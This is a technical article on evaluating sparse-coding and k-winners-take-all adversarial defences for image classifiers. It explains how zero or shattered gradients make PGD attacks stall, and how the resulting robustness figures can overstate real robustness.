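# Attacking sparse coding defences that have no usable gradient: backward-pass approximations and gradient smoothing

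## Gradient-based attacks and sparse coding front ends

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. For images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice, so a network may label a picture as a frog when a person still sees a cat. Researchers have studied this effect in neural networks since about 2013 and have proposed many defences, but later attacks broke many of them.

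One family of defences puts an extra stage, called a front end, before a standard classifier. The front end rewrites the image as a sparse code, which describes each small patch using only a few nonzero coefficients out of many possible ones. Some designs then round these coefficients to a handful of fixed values, in the hope that rounding removes small perturbations. This is hard to check because standard attacks follow derivatives, and the derivative of a rounded code is zero almost everywhere. An attack may therefore fail only because it has no usable gradient. To get around this, attackers replace these derivatives with substitutes, and sometimes average gradients over many nearby inputs. The credibility of any robustness figure for such a defence depends on how good the substitutes are.

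### Perturbations, attackers and scores

In this section, x is an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, y is its correct label and e is the perturbation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to x under some distance measure and that the classifier labels wrongly. The most common measure is the l∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of ε on this norm lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of e, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, also tested an l1 limit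 of 30, which would let an attacker change thirty pixel values from 0 to 1 if the rest stayed the same.

Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, use a linear classifier to explain how changing pixel values by only eight brightness levels can do harm. A linear classifier scores an image by a weighted sum wᵀx of its pixel values, so a perturbation e shifts the score by wᵀe. If each value can change by at most ε, the worst perturbation adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. This shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32×3 = 3,072 pixel values, so at ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96 times the average absolute weight. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel and shift the score by roughly twice that average. The attack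 works because thousands of tiny changes all push the score in the same direction, and its effect grows with the size of the image. Deep networks are not linear, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that they are close to linear over such short distances.

How well an attacker can coordinate depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. Some black-box attackers can submit images and read the predicted label. Others have only the training data. In a transfer attack, they train a separate source model, compute perturbations on it, and hope that these also work on the target. Since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, a black-box attack that does better is a sign that the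 white-box evaluation did not make full use of the available information.

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Ideally, one would measure the share it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, but nobody can try them all. An attack tries only some and can miss harmful ones. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on that share, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

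Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, acknowledge that one can never be certain a given attack finds the most harmful example. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack breaks a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack works. The strength of the attack matters in practice. In the 2021 tests, the same sparse coding defence scored 46.9% under a baseline attack and 37.3% under a better-tuned version of it. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recalls that AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks, lowered the scores of many models that had looked reliable.

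### Projected gradient descent

Finding a good perturbation is an optimisation problem. Let f be the classifier and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\|e\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+e),\, y).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps that increase the loss. It is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. For one image, it works as follows.

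1. Start from a random perturbation, drawing each entry of e uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Run the classifier on x + e, compute the loss, and propagate derivatives back to the pixels. The result is the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.
3. Step: change every entry of e by a small fixed amount δ in the direction that raises the loss.
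4. Clip: bring any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε back to its edge, and keep the image itself between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. Then restart from a new random point. The image counts as broken if any of the restarts ends in a wrong label.

Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line, here in the notation of Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*:

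$$e_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big[\, e_i + \delta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_e L(f(x+e_i),\, y)\big)\big].$$

Taking the sign of the gradient keeps the direction of each derivative and discards its size, which suits a limit that applies to each pixel value separately. The same group's 2021 paper instead writes the update with the gradient divided by its norm. Taken literally, this formula moves the most influential pixel value by δ and the others by less in the l∞ case.

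The numbers of steps and restarts matter a good deal. Bakiskan and colleagues attacked their 2021 defence with 40 steps of size ε/8 and 100 restarts, or 4,000 gradient computations per image. Each full step is 1/255, so 40 of them could cover 40/255. The permitted range for a pixel value is 16/255 wide, so each run can cross it and come back. For a small network on pictures of clothing, Durgule used only 20 steps of ε/4 and three restarts.

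Mądry and colleagues tested how much the results of projected gradient descent (PGD) depend on where it starts. For five images from MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each and compared the final losses. The end points lay far apart, but the losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will find much better perturbations than PGD does. The conjecture has held up well enough for PGD to remain a default, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. But the experiments used networks with ordinary layers, through which gradients flow, so they don't show whether the conjecture holds for models that block gradients.

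Some defences draw random numbers every time they run, so two passes over the same image give different gradients. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many such draws at one fixed input to estimate the gradient of the model's average behaviour.

### How one flat layer blocks the gradient

Step 2 of PGD rests on the chain rule, and the chain rule is where a quantised front end does its damage. Split the defended classifier into three stages. The first turns the image into coefficients, z = a(x). The second turns the coefficients into a code, s = q(z). The third, h, contains everything after that, including the loss, so that the loss is h(s). The gradient at the pixels is then a product,

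$$\nabla_x L \;=\; J_a(x)^{\top}\, J_q(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_s h(s),$$

where J_a and J_q are the tables of partial derivatives of the first two stages. Backpropagation evaluates it from right to left. It starts with the sensitivity of the loss to the code, multiplies by the derivatives of q, and then by those of a.

Now let q be flat at the current point, so that every entry of J_q is zero. The product is then zero whatever the other two factors are, so the gradient that reaches the image is zero even if the loss is highly sensitive to the code and the coefficients vary smoothly with the pixels. One flat layer is enough to cause this, however many well-behaved layers come before or after it, provided that the whole signal passes through it. A network with a second path from image to output that bypasses q would still deliver the gradient along that path, but the front ends discussed here have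 no such path.

When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so PGD stays at its random starting point for all 40 steps, and a hundred restarts amount to a hundred random guesses. In the version that divides the gradient by its norm, the update is zero divided by zero. EOT does not help, because the gradients it averages are all zero.

None of this makes the model robust. A derivative describes infinitesimal changes, but the attacker can make small finite ones. A perturbation of 8/255 can move a coefficient across a nearby jump in q that the derivative does not reflect.

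### Why sparsity might help at all

Sparse coding is of interest as a defence mainly because sparsity may remove part of the perturbation itself, in addition to the gradient being hidden by rounding. This argument goes back to the 2018 paper by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, which made it for a linear classifier.

Suppose an image with N pixel values can be described exactly by K coefficients, with K much smaller than N, in a known orthonormal basis (a set of N mutually perpendicular patterns of unit length). The sparsifying front end computes all N coefficients of the incoming image, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the others to zero, and converts the result back to pixels. A clean image comes through unchanged, but only the part of a perturbation that lies along the K retained patterns survives. The perturbation did its damage through thousands of coordinated changes, and the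 front end removes most of the directions in which the attacker could coordinate them.

With no front end, the worst shift in the score grows in proportion to N. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that with the front end, the shift grows in proportion to K if the attacker knows the classifier but not the front end, so the defence shrinks the attack by a factor of K/N. If the attacker also knows the front end, the factor is K/N times some power of log N. This second result requires basis patterns that each cover only a small part of the image (in the theorem, patterns whose l1 norm grows no faster than log N). In their first experiment, the sparsity is 2%, so the front end keeps about 16 coefficients for a 784-pixel digit.

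The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The image must be exactly sparse. The perturbation must not change which K coefficients are largest, which holds when the smallest retained coefficient exceeds 2ε times the largest l1 norm of any basis pattern. The proof also averages over classifiers with random, independent weights, which trained classifiers do not have. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some attenuation but does not guarantee it for any particular network. Its prediction held in a simple case, a linear classifier for pairs of handwritten digits, where accuracy under the fully informed attack at ε = 0.1 rose from 0.25% to 95.37%.

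The 2018 front end passes on the exact values of the K coefficients it retains, so those coefficients still carry whatever remains of the perturbation. As long as the selection of coefficients stays the same, the front end is a linear projection with a usable derivative. Later designs from the same laboratory, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, aim to stop the retained coefficients from carrying the perturbation, but the step that does this has zero gradient.

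### One image through the 2021 front end

In the defence that Bakiskan and colleagues published in 2021, the encoder slides a window of 4×4 pixels across a CIFAR-10 image, two pixels at a time. This gives ⌊(32 − 4)/2⌋ + 1 = 15 positions in each direction and 225 patches in all, each a list of 4×4×3 = 48 numbers. Because the windows overlap, a pixel away from the border belongs to four patches.

The encoder then takes the inner product of every patch with each of the 500 atoms in a dictionary. An atom is a colour pattern of 48 numbers with Euclidean length 1, and the inner product is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of patch and atom. The resulting coefficient is large and positive if the patch resembles the atom, large and negative if it resembles the atom's photographic negative, and near zero if the two have little in common. This step is an ordinary convolution layer with the atoms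 as its filters, so gradients pass through it easily. It turns the 3,072 pixel values into a 15×15×500 block of 112,500 coefficients.

The dictionary has about ten times as many atoms as a patch has numbers so that a typical patch matches a few atoms strongly and most weakly. The encoder can then discard most coefficients and still keep the main content of the patch. Bakiskan and colleagues plot the coefficients of a typical patch beside the first-layer outputs of a standard network, and judge those outputs unsuitable for sparse coding. In the 2020 paper, they describe the outputs as clustered around zero.

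The encoder then applies top-T selection, keeping the T = 15 coefficients largest in absolute value in each patch and setting the other 485 to zero. This leaves at most 3,375 of the 112,500 coefficients nonzero.

The last encoder step is the ternary activation, which maps every surviving coefficient to one of three values. Write c for the coefficient of atom d in some patch, and ‖d‖₁ for the atom's l1 norm. The output is

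$$\bar c = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(c)\,\|d\|_1 & \text{if } |c| \ge \beta\,\epsilon\,\|d\|_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with β = 3 and ε = 8/255. The factor ‖d‖₁ in the output is a convenience that gives more weight to atoms with a higher threshold, and the decoder could learn such weights on its own. The factor in the threshold is what matters. A perturbation e changes the coefficient by dᵀe, and if no entry of e exceeds ε, this change cannot exceed ε‖d‖₁. The threshold is thus three times the most that an attacker within the limit can do to that coefficient. Dividing both sides by ‖d‖₁ gives another reading. The coefficient survives if a signed, weighted average of the pixel values in the patch reaches 24/255. A patch in which every pixel value lies below 24/255, which is to say a nearly black one, always gets an all-zero code.

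For illustration, suppose that ‖d‖₁ is 5. The threshold is then about 0.47, and the attacker can move the coefficient by at most 0.157 in either direction. Suppose also that the atom makes the top 15 in three patches, with coefficients 0.90, 0.41 and −0.62, so the clean code records +5, 0 and −5. The attacker can lower the first coefficient to 0.743, but its code stays at +5. Raising the second to 0.567 changes its code from 0 to +5, and shrinking the third to −0.463, just inside the threshold, changes its code from −5 to 0. The attacker cannot turn +5 into −5, because the coefficient would have to move by at least 0.94. In general, with β = 3, only coefficients whose clean size lies between 2ε‖d‖₁ and 4ε‖d‖₁ can cross the threshold. The attacker's other option is to change the selection, by pushing one coefficient out of the top 15 and another in.

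The arithmetic therefore shows that the encoder restricts the attacker, and this restriction does not depend on missing gradients. It does not show how many of the 3,375 surviving coefficients lie in the vulnerable band, or how much the classifier's output changes when some of them flip. Measuring that requires an attack that can find which coefficients to flip.

The encoder's output passes to the decoder, a small network of three transposed convolution layers, each followed by a ReLU that sets negative values to zero. The layers spread each position of a coarse grid over a larger area, which brings the 15×15 grid back to full size. The decoder's output has the shape of the original image, 32×32×3, but the decoder is trained only to make it useful to the classifier, not to reproduce the image. The classifier is a ResNet-32, a standard 32-layer image network. Bakiskan and colleagues chose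 it over the wider variant common in the literature because strong attacks on it take less computing time.

Training happens in two stages. The dictionary comes first, and without labels. A standard algorithm searches for 500 atoms, and for coefficients α that go with them, such that a few atoms suffice to rebuild each patch p of the training images:

$$\min_{D,\,\alpha}\; \sum_{p} \Big( \tfrac12 \,\| p - D\alpha_p \|_2^2 + \lambda \,\|\alpha_p\|_1 \Big).$$

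The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, with λ = 1, penalises large and numerous coefficients. After 1,000 iterations, the atoms are final and the α's are no longer needed. For a new image, the encoder only takes inner products with the atoms and does not solve this problem. The second stage trains the decoder and classifier together on labelled images for 70 epochs with cross-entropy loss.

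Both stages use only clean images. The leading alternative, adversarial training, runs PGD against the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the perturbed images correctly. This takes a lot of computation and ties the result to one kind of perturbation. In the sparse coding defence, the perturbation limit appears only as the ε in the threshold. The missing derivative doesn't hinder training either, because the weights being adjusted are in the decoder and the classifier, which both come after the code. The gradient therefore only has to be propagated back to the code, whereas an attacker needs to propagate it back to the input image.

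### The random version of 2020

The 2020 version of the defence uses the same patches, dictionary size and threshold rule, but selects coefficients less strictly, keeping T = 50 per patch. It then drops each of these independently with probability 0.95 and applies the ternary activation to the rest. On average, 2.5 coefficients per patch remain after dropout, and about 8% of patches have none left. Dropout is normally switched off after training, but Bakiskan and colleagues keep it on at test time. They run each image through the encoder ten times and average the class probabilities.

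They borrow the idea from the noise in biological synapses, but also give a practical reason. If an attacker forces a new coefficient into the top 50, it has a one in twenty chance of being kept in any given run, and about a 40% chance of being kept at least once in ten runs. If an attacker removes one, the decoder can tolerate the loss because it was trained with far more coefficients missing. The randomness also means that attacks on this version need EOT, which the group ran with 40 draws averaged per step. The 2021 version removes the randomness and relies on the tighter selection alone. The group's own experiments had supported this change, since a deterministic encoder with T = 1 had done almost exactly as well as the random one under their strongest attack.

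### Codes from an iterative solver

Taking inner products and keeping the largest is a shortcut. In most of the sparse coding literature the code of an image is the solution of the minimisation problem above with the dictionary held fixed, and computing it takes an iterative solver. A common one in work on robustness is the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues proposed as a model of how neurons might do the job. Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *LCANets++*, use it inside a classifier for spoken words. Each atom has an internal state u and an output a, which is u after a threshold. In matrix form, for a single patch x and a dictionary D, the states follow

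$$\tau\,\frac{du}{dt} = D^{\top}x - u - D^{\top}D\,a + a.$$

The first term is the inner product of the patch with each atom, which the Santa Barbara encoder also computes. The second term makes each state decay. The third inhibits every atom in proportion to its overlap with active atoms, and the last cancels the inhibition that an atom would exert on itself. The states settle when the active atoms together account for the patch.

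If two atoms are nearly identical, they have nearly the same inner product with a patch, so top-T selection may well use two of its fifteen places on them. Under LCA, the stronger atom suppresses the other, but the computation takes longer. Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues (2024) report in *WARP-LCA* that LCA usually needs hundreds of iterations, and they train a separate network to predict a good starting state. The type of threshold also affects the code. A soft threshold subtracts a constant from large states, so the output grows smoothly from zero, while a hard threshold lets the output jump, which gives sparser codes but makes the optimisation problem harder.

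*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) recasts a network's convolution layers as sparse coding over a learned dictionary. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) projects the input onto principal components with few nonzero entries.

Unlike a ternary code, the output of a soft-threshold LCA layer varies continuously with the input, so the layer has a gradient. The attacker may have to carry that gradient back through a long chain of solver steps, where it can shrink or explode, but this has not protected a single layer much. When Dibbo and colleagues ran PGD against a speech classifier with one LCA layer at the front, its accuracy fell below 1% at perturbation sizes of 0.016 and above, lower than that of the plain network without sparse coding.

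## Why gradient attacks stall at the sparse code

A few points without a derivative don't stop a gradient attack, which depends on how the function behaves on either side of them. The speech classifier that PGD broke almost completely has a soft threshold in its first layer, which has no derivative at the point where it switches on. The ternary activation also has no derivative at its switching points, yet plain PGD fails against it. Papers often call both functions "non-differentiable", which is correct but of little use to an attacker.

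### Kinks, jumps and flat steps

Take one coefficient c and a threshold θ. Instead of the ternary activation, a sparse coding layer might apply a soft threshold S or a hard threshold H:

$$S(c)=\mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-\theta,\,0),\qquad H(c)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } |c|\ge\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose θ is 0.47 and the atom has an l1 norm of 5, so the ternary activation outputs 5, 0 or −5. The attacker lowers c from 0.50 to 0.46. A gradient attack predicts the effect by multiplying the derivative at 0.50 by the change of −0.04.

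| Function | Output at 0.50 | Output at 0.46 | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold (kink) | 0.03 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Hard threshold (jump) | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Ternary activation (flat step) | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

At a kink, the output is continuous and only the slope changes. The prediction for the soft threshold is off by 0.01, which is how far the coefficient moved past the kink. Smaller steps make the error smaller, and PGD computes a new gradient after every step. ReLU has the same kind of kink at zero, and PGD works well on networks with huge numbers of ReLUs. ReLU is also flat for negative inputs, and the soft threshold is flat for small coefficients, but the active units have slope 1, and the gradient reaches the image through them.

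The attacker still gets a gradient at a jump, and it is correct for changes that stay on one side. But it leaves out the drop just below the threshold, so the prediction for the hard threshold is about twelve times too small. The gradient can also point the wrong way. If raising c slightly would increase the loss a little but removing c would increase it a lot, an attacker who follows the gradient will raise c.

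Top-T selection is also discontinuous, with a threshold that depends on the other coefficients in the patch. When two coefficients swap places at the cut-off, one vanishes from the code and the other appears at full size. Between swaps, the selected coefficients pass through with slope 1 and the others with slope 0, so the attacker still has a usable gradient. In 2020, Bakiskan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder that kept 50 of 500 channels and did not round them. It classified 91.33% of images correctly when they were clean and 0.06% under attack. This shows that selection alone need not stop a gradient attack, but it doesn't measure what selection contributes to the full defence, because the channels came from ordinary supervised training and not from a fixed dictionary.

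The ternary activation is the only one of the three whose derivative is zero on both sides of its threshold, so neither switched-off nor switched-on coefficients can carry a gradient back to the image. Standard software also assigns the sign function a derivative of zero, so the attack usually finishes without an error message.

### What PGD does with a zero gradient

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the PGD step in a form that covers both versions of the attack:

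$$g=\arg\max_{\|v\|_p\le 1} v^{\top}\nabla_x L .$$

The attacker looks for the direction v of limited length along which the loss rises fastest. This is the sign of the gradient under an l∞ limit, and the gradient divided by its Euclidean length under an l2 limit. If the gradient is zero, the predicted rise in loss is zero for every v, so the formula does not determine a direction and the attack's next step depends on how the program handles this case.

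With the sign rule, the perturbation stays at its random starting point, and random perturbations barely move the coefficients. If every pixel value changes independently by a random amount between −ε and ε, the coefficient of a unit-length atom shifts with a standard deviation of ε/√3, or about 0.018 at ε = 8/255. Lowering a coefficient from 0.60 to 0.47 requires a shift of about seven standard deviations, so even a hundred random restarts will almost never produce one.

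Dividing the gradient by its norm can cause a worse failure when the gradient is zero, because zero divided by zero gives "not a number", which spreads from the perturbation to the image and then to the class scores. Some programs will then pick an arbitrary label and count the attack as successful, while others will count it as failed, so the reported accuracy can be too low or too high. Programmers often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid the invalid value, but the perturbation still doesn't change.

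A gradient that is very small but not zero has a different effect, because both rules discard its length. A gradient of size 10⁻¹⁰ produces as large a step as a gradient of size 1. If the gradient's direction is informative, its small size doesn't weaken the attack. If the direction is mostly rounding error, the perturbation wanders, which can look like a properly running attack that fails.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces an automatic check for the exact-zero case. Before the attack runs, the check computes the input gradient on a small random sample of images and raises a flag if, for any image, the gradient's norm is zero or the computation returns an error. The check catches both versions of the problem and takes little compute.

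Athalye and colleagues point out that an attack with no limit on the perturbation should defeat any classifier, so one that doesn't is faulty. This older test is less dependable here. If stalled PGD starts from the clean image, the test reveals the fault, because accuracy stays at its clean value however large the limit. But if PGD starts from a random point, a large enough limit fills the image with noise and the classifier fails anyway, so the attack may seem to pass the test even though the gradient contributed nothing.

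### What the threshold allows

The attacker's options depend on how far a coefficient can move, so a zero gradient alone doesn't show how easy the model is to break. Hölder's inequality limits the shift to ε‖d‖₁ for an atom d. The attacker reaches this limit by raising every pixel by ε where the atom is positive and lowering it by ε where the atom is negative. For the atom with l1 norm 5, the largest shift is 0.157 and the threshold is 0.471, so the attacker can switch a coefficient on or off only if its clean size is between about 0.314 and 0.627.

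In 2020, Bakiskan and colleagues showed that choosing β > 1 guarantees that an attacker cannot reverse any sign in the code. β > ½ is enough for this, because a reversal takes a shift of 2βε‖d‖₁ and the attacker can manage at most ε‖d‖₁. Choosing β > 1 also stops the attacker from switching on a coefficient that starts at zero, as it does when the patch is orthogonal to the atom.

The range scales with the atom's l1 norm, which is between 1 and about 6.9 for an atom of unit length with 48 entries, so thresholds run from 0.094 to 0.652. The range also treats each coefficient separately. Each pixel value has only one perturbation, yet it can belong to four patches, each with up to fifteen selected atoms, so a change that lowers one coefficient may raise another that the attacker also wanted to lower. Pixel values close to 0 or 1 limit the perturbation further. The number of coefficients in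 the range is therefore an upper limit on how many the attacker can switch through the threshold, and the true number is probably much lower.

The attacker can also change which coefficients are selected. An unselected coefficient can displace a selected one if the attacker can close the gap between their sizes. For two atoms, each with l1 norm 5, that gap can be at most 0.314. The new coefficient enters the code only if it also exceeds its own threshold.

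All of this assumes an l∞ limit. In 2021, Bakiskan and colleagues used the same mechanism to explain their defence's resistance to l2 and l1 attacks, saying that these too only switch entries between zero and nonzero. This is a theorem only for l∞ attacks. With their l2 limit of 0.6, an attacker can use all of it on one patch and, if the pixel range permits, shift one coefficient by 0.6. That is enough to switch on a coefficient that starts at zero, or to reverse the sign of one just above the threshold if the atom's l1 norm is below about 3.2. Their explanation may well still hold for typical attacks, since these spread the perturbation over the image.

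The encoder thus limits which coefficients an attacker can change, and also makes the vulnerable ones hard to find with gradients. For the atom with l1 norm 5, no perturbation within the l∞ limit can push a coefficient of 0.70 below the threshold, but a coefficient of 0.50 can easily be pushed below it. The derivative is zero in both cases, so plain PGD cannot distinguish them.

A score from plain PGD includes both the restriction and the concealment, but only the restriction should count as robustness. On the 2021 defence, plain PGD would leave accuracy close to the clean value of 85.45%, apart from any images that random noise alone breaks. The group's own attack, which used substitute derivatives, reduced accuracy to 37.33%. If noise breaks few images, most of this 48-percentage-point gap is due to concealment. Concealment may also account for some of the remaining 37.33%.

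### A network built to have useless gradients

In the Santa Barbara front ends, the missing gradient is a by-product of rounding. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, made useless gradients the purpose of the design. They replace the ReLUs of an ordinary network with an activation that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero:

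$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A layer with N outputs keeps k = ⌊γN⌋ of them. The sparsity ratio γ is the same throughout the network, and the main experiments use 0.1 and 0.2. A convolution layer selects its k outputs from all channels and positions together.

This resembles top-T selection, but it ranks signed values instead of absolute ones, covers a whole layer instead of a patch, repeats at every layer, and does no rounding. As long as the winners in every layer stay the same, the network is a linear function of the image, with an ordinary gradient that is generally not zero. Unlike the linear pieces of a ReLU network, these pieces do not meet at their edges, so the output jumps when the winners change.

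When unit j overtakes unit i at the cut-off, both have the same value x*. The next layer loses the contribution of unit i and gains that of unit j, so its input jumps by (W_j − W_i)x*, where W_i and W_j are the weights attached to the two units. A smaller k puts the cut-off higher in the ranking, which makes x* and therefore the jump larger. The jump can then change which units win in the next layer, and so on through the network.

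To show that such jumps lie close to every input, Xiao and colleagues prove a theorem about one layer with m inputs, random Gaussian weights and no bias, as at the start of training. If the layer is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, every input that differs from x by more than a certain amount has a different set of winners. Only differences in direction count, because multiplying an input by a positive constant does not change the ranking. Let ρ be the square of this difference relative to the length of x. The required width is then of order

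$$\frac{m}{\gamma\rho}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\rho}.$$

The wider the layer, the smaller the change that is certain to alter the winners.

The theorem's width condition is very hard to meet. A CIFAR-10 image has m = 3,072 pixel values. If they average about one half, a perturbation of 8/255 changes the image by about 6%, so ρ is about 0.004. With γ = 0.1 and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the formula requires more than 100 million outputs. The widest layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 65,000. The theorem explains why wider layers have finer pieces, but it shows little about the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested.

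Plots of trained networks provide better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues moved clean images along a random direction and plotted the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. Within a perturbation of 0.1%, the gap stays roughly constant, jumps to another level, and stays constant again. The gradient is valid on each plateau, but the plateaus are far narrower than a PGD step of 1/255, so each step crosses several jumps and the gradient does not predict the result. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated heavily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

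A network like this can still be trained, even though training also follows gradients and the output jumps when the weights change as well as when the image does. Xiao and colleagues also prove that in a wide enough layer, any two training images that are not scaled copies of each other have, with high probability, no winners in common. Training can then adjust the weights for one image almost independently of those for another. In real networks the sets of winners overlap somewhat, but a small weight update still changes the winners for only a few images, and these jumps nearly disappear in a loss summed over all images. An attacker works on one image at a time, so has no such sum to smooth the loss. Training converges slowly when γ is below 0.2, so to reach those values the group starts with a larger γ and lowers it in small steps, training for two epochs after each.

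The scores looked good in 2019. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031, a normally trained ResNet-18 with γ = 0.1 kept 13.1% accuracy under the most damaging attack tried, while its ReLU counterpart fell to 0%. With adversarial training, the two networks kept 50.7% and 43.6%, respectively. However, clean accuracy fell by about four points.

Xiao and colleagues knew that attackers had defeated earlier gradient-hiding defences with smooth approximations, but argued that this would fail against a k-winners-take-all network. They knew of no smooth approximation to such a network. Even if one existed for the activation, they argued, an attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would accumulate until the estimated gradient was useless.

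The argument applies only to attackers who imitate the network layer by layer. An attacker can also run the real network at many nearby inputs and measure how the loss changes, without approximating any layer. Xiao and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind. Their black-box tests were all transfer attacks, including some from independently trained copies of the target. These attacks did worse than PGD, so the researchers saw no sign of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because two networks trained from different random starting weights can differ greatly internally, and perturbations made for one often fail on the other. An attack that averages over nearby inputs later defeated the defence.

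### Rounding the output of an undefended network

Tramèr and colleagues trace the error to an assumption that gradient-based attacks are always stronger than attacks that only query the model. They refute it with a thought experiment in which an undefended network's final class scores are rounded extremely finely. This rounding makes every gradient zero or undefined.

Suppose the network's output scores are rounded to the nearest millionth. A predicted label can change only if the two highest scores are within about a millionth of each other, so nearly every image, clean or perturbed, keeps its label. The perturbations that fooled the network before still fool it, but PGD now stalls before finding them. The undefended ResNet-32 in the 2021 sparse coding experiments classified 92.66% of clean images correctly and 0% under PGD. With rounded outputs, its accuracy under plain PGD would be close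 to 92.66%, even though the network is as fragile as before.

The attacker can easily get around the rounding step by deleting it and attacking the original network, or by estimating the gradient with finite differences. The second method involves changing the input slightly, running the network again and dividing the change in the score by the change in the input. It works because the score changes by far more than a millionth.

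Tramèr and colleagues found much the same flaw in a published defence based on error-correcting codes, which passed its outputs through log(exp(y)). This function mathematically returns y unchanged, but computing it made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) notes that gradient masking may make gradient attacks fail without shrinking the space of adversarial perturbations. If a defence contains non-differentiable parts, the paper recommends adding the same parts to an undefended model and verifying that the attack still succeeds. If the attack fails on that model, the problem is with the attack.

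The ternary activation is harder to attack than finely rounded scores. Its steps are coarse enough to restrict the attacker, as the threshold arithmetic shows. Removing the activation also gives the attacker a different model, because the decoder was trained only on ternary codes. Finite differences can fail too, if the attacker changes the input too little at a time.

In the 2021 evaluation, for example, Bakiskan and colleagues ran ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), an attack that estimates the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. On 100 correctly classified images per model, it always fooled the undefended network and the two adversarially trained ones, but it fooled the sparse coding defence on only 7%. The example atom shows why. Its 48 entries have an average size of about 0.10, so changing one pixel value by 8/255 moves the coefficient by about 0.003. That almost never carries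 the coefficient across a threshold, so the code stays the same and the estimated derivative is zero. Changing all 48 values together in the right directions moves the coefficient by 0.157. The group acknowledged that the result shows only that this type of attack does not apply to the defence, not that the defence is secure. Carlini and colleagues had already warned that ZOO can fail when the loss is difficult to optimise over.

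### Types of gradient masking

Gradient masking is the general term for gradients that are useless to an attacker. A network can acquire it in training, for instance by learning gradients that point in the wrong direction. When a defence's design makes it unavoidable, Athalye and colleagues call it obfuscated gradients. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 machine learning conference relied on obfuscated gradients, for which they distinguish three causes.

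Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. The ternary activation and the log(exp(y)) step both shatter gradients. K-winners-take-all does too, although Xiao and colleagues presented it as a different kind of method, one that destroys the gradient where earlier methods only hid it. An attacker gets no direction from the ternary activation and a misleading one from k-winners-take-all.

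Stochastic gradients come from random numbers the model draws when it runs. The 2020 front end has stochastic gradients because of its dropout and shattered gradients because of its ternary activation, so an attacker has to deal with both.

Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, because the computation then behaves like an extremely deep network. The solver steps of an LCA layer carry this risk, even though its soft threshold is differentiable except at a kink. For defences with this kind of optimisation loop, Athalye and colleagues rewrite the input in terms of a new variable, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

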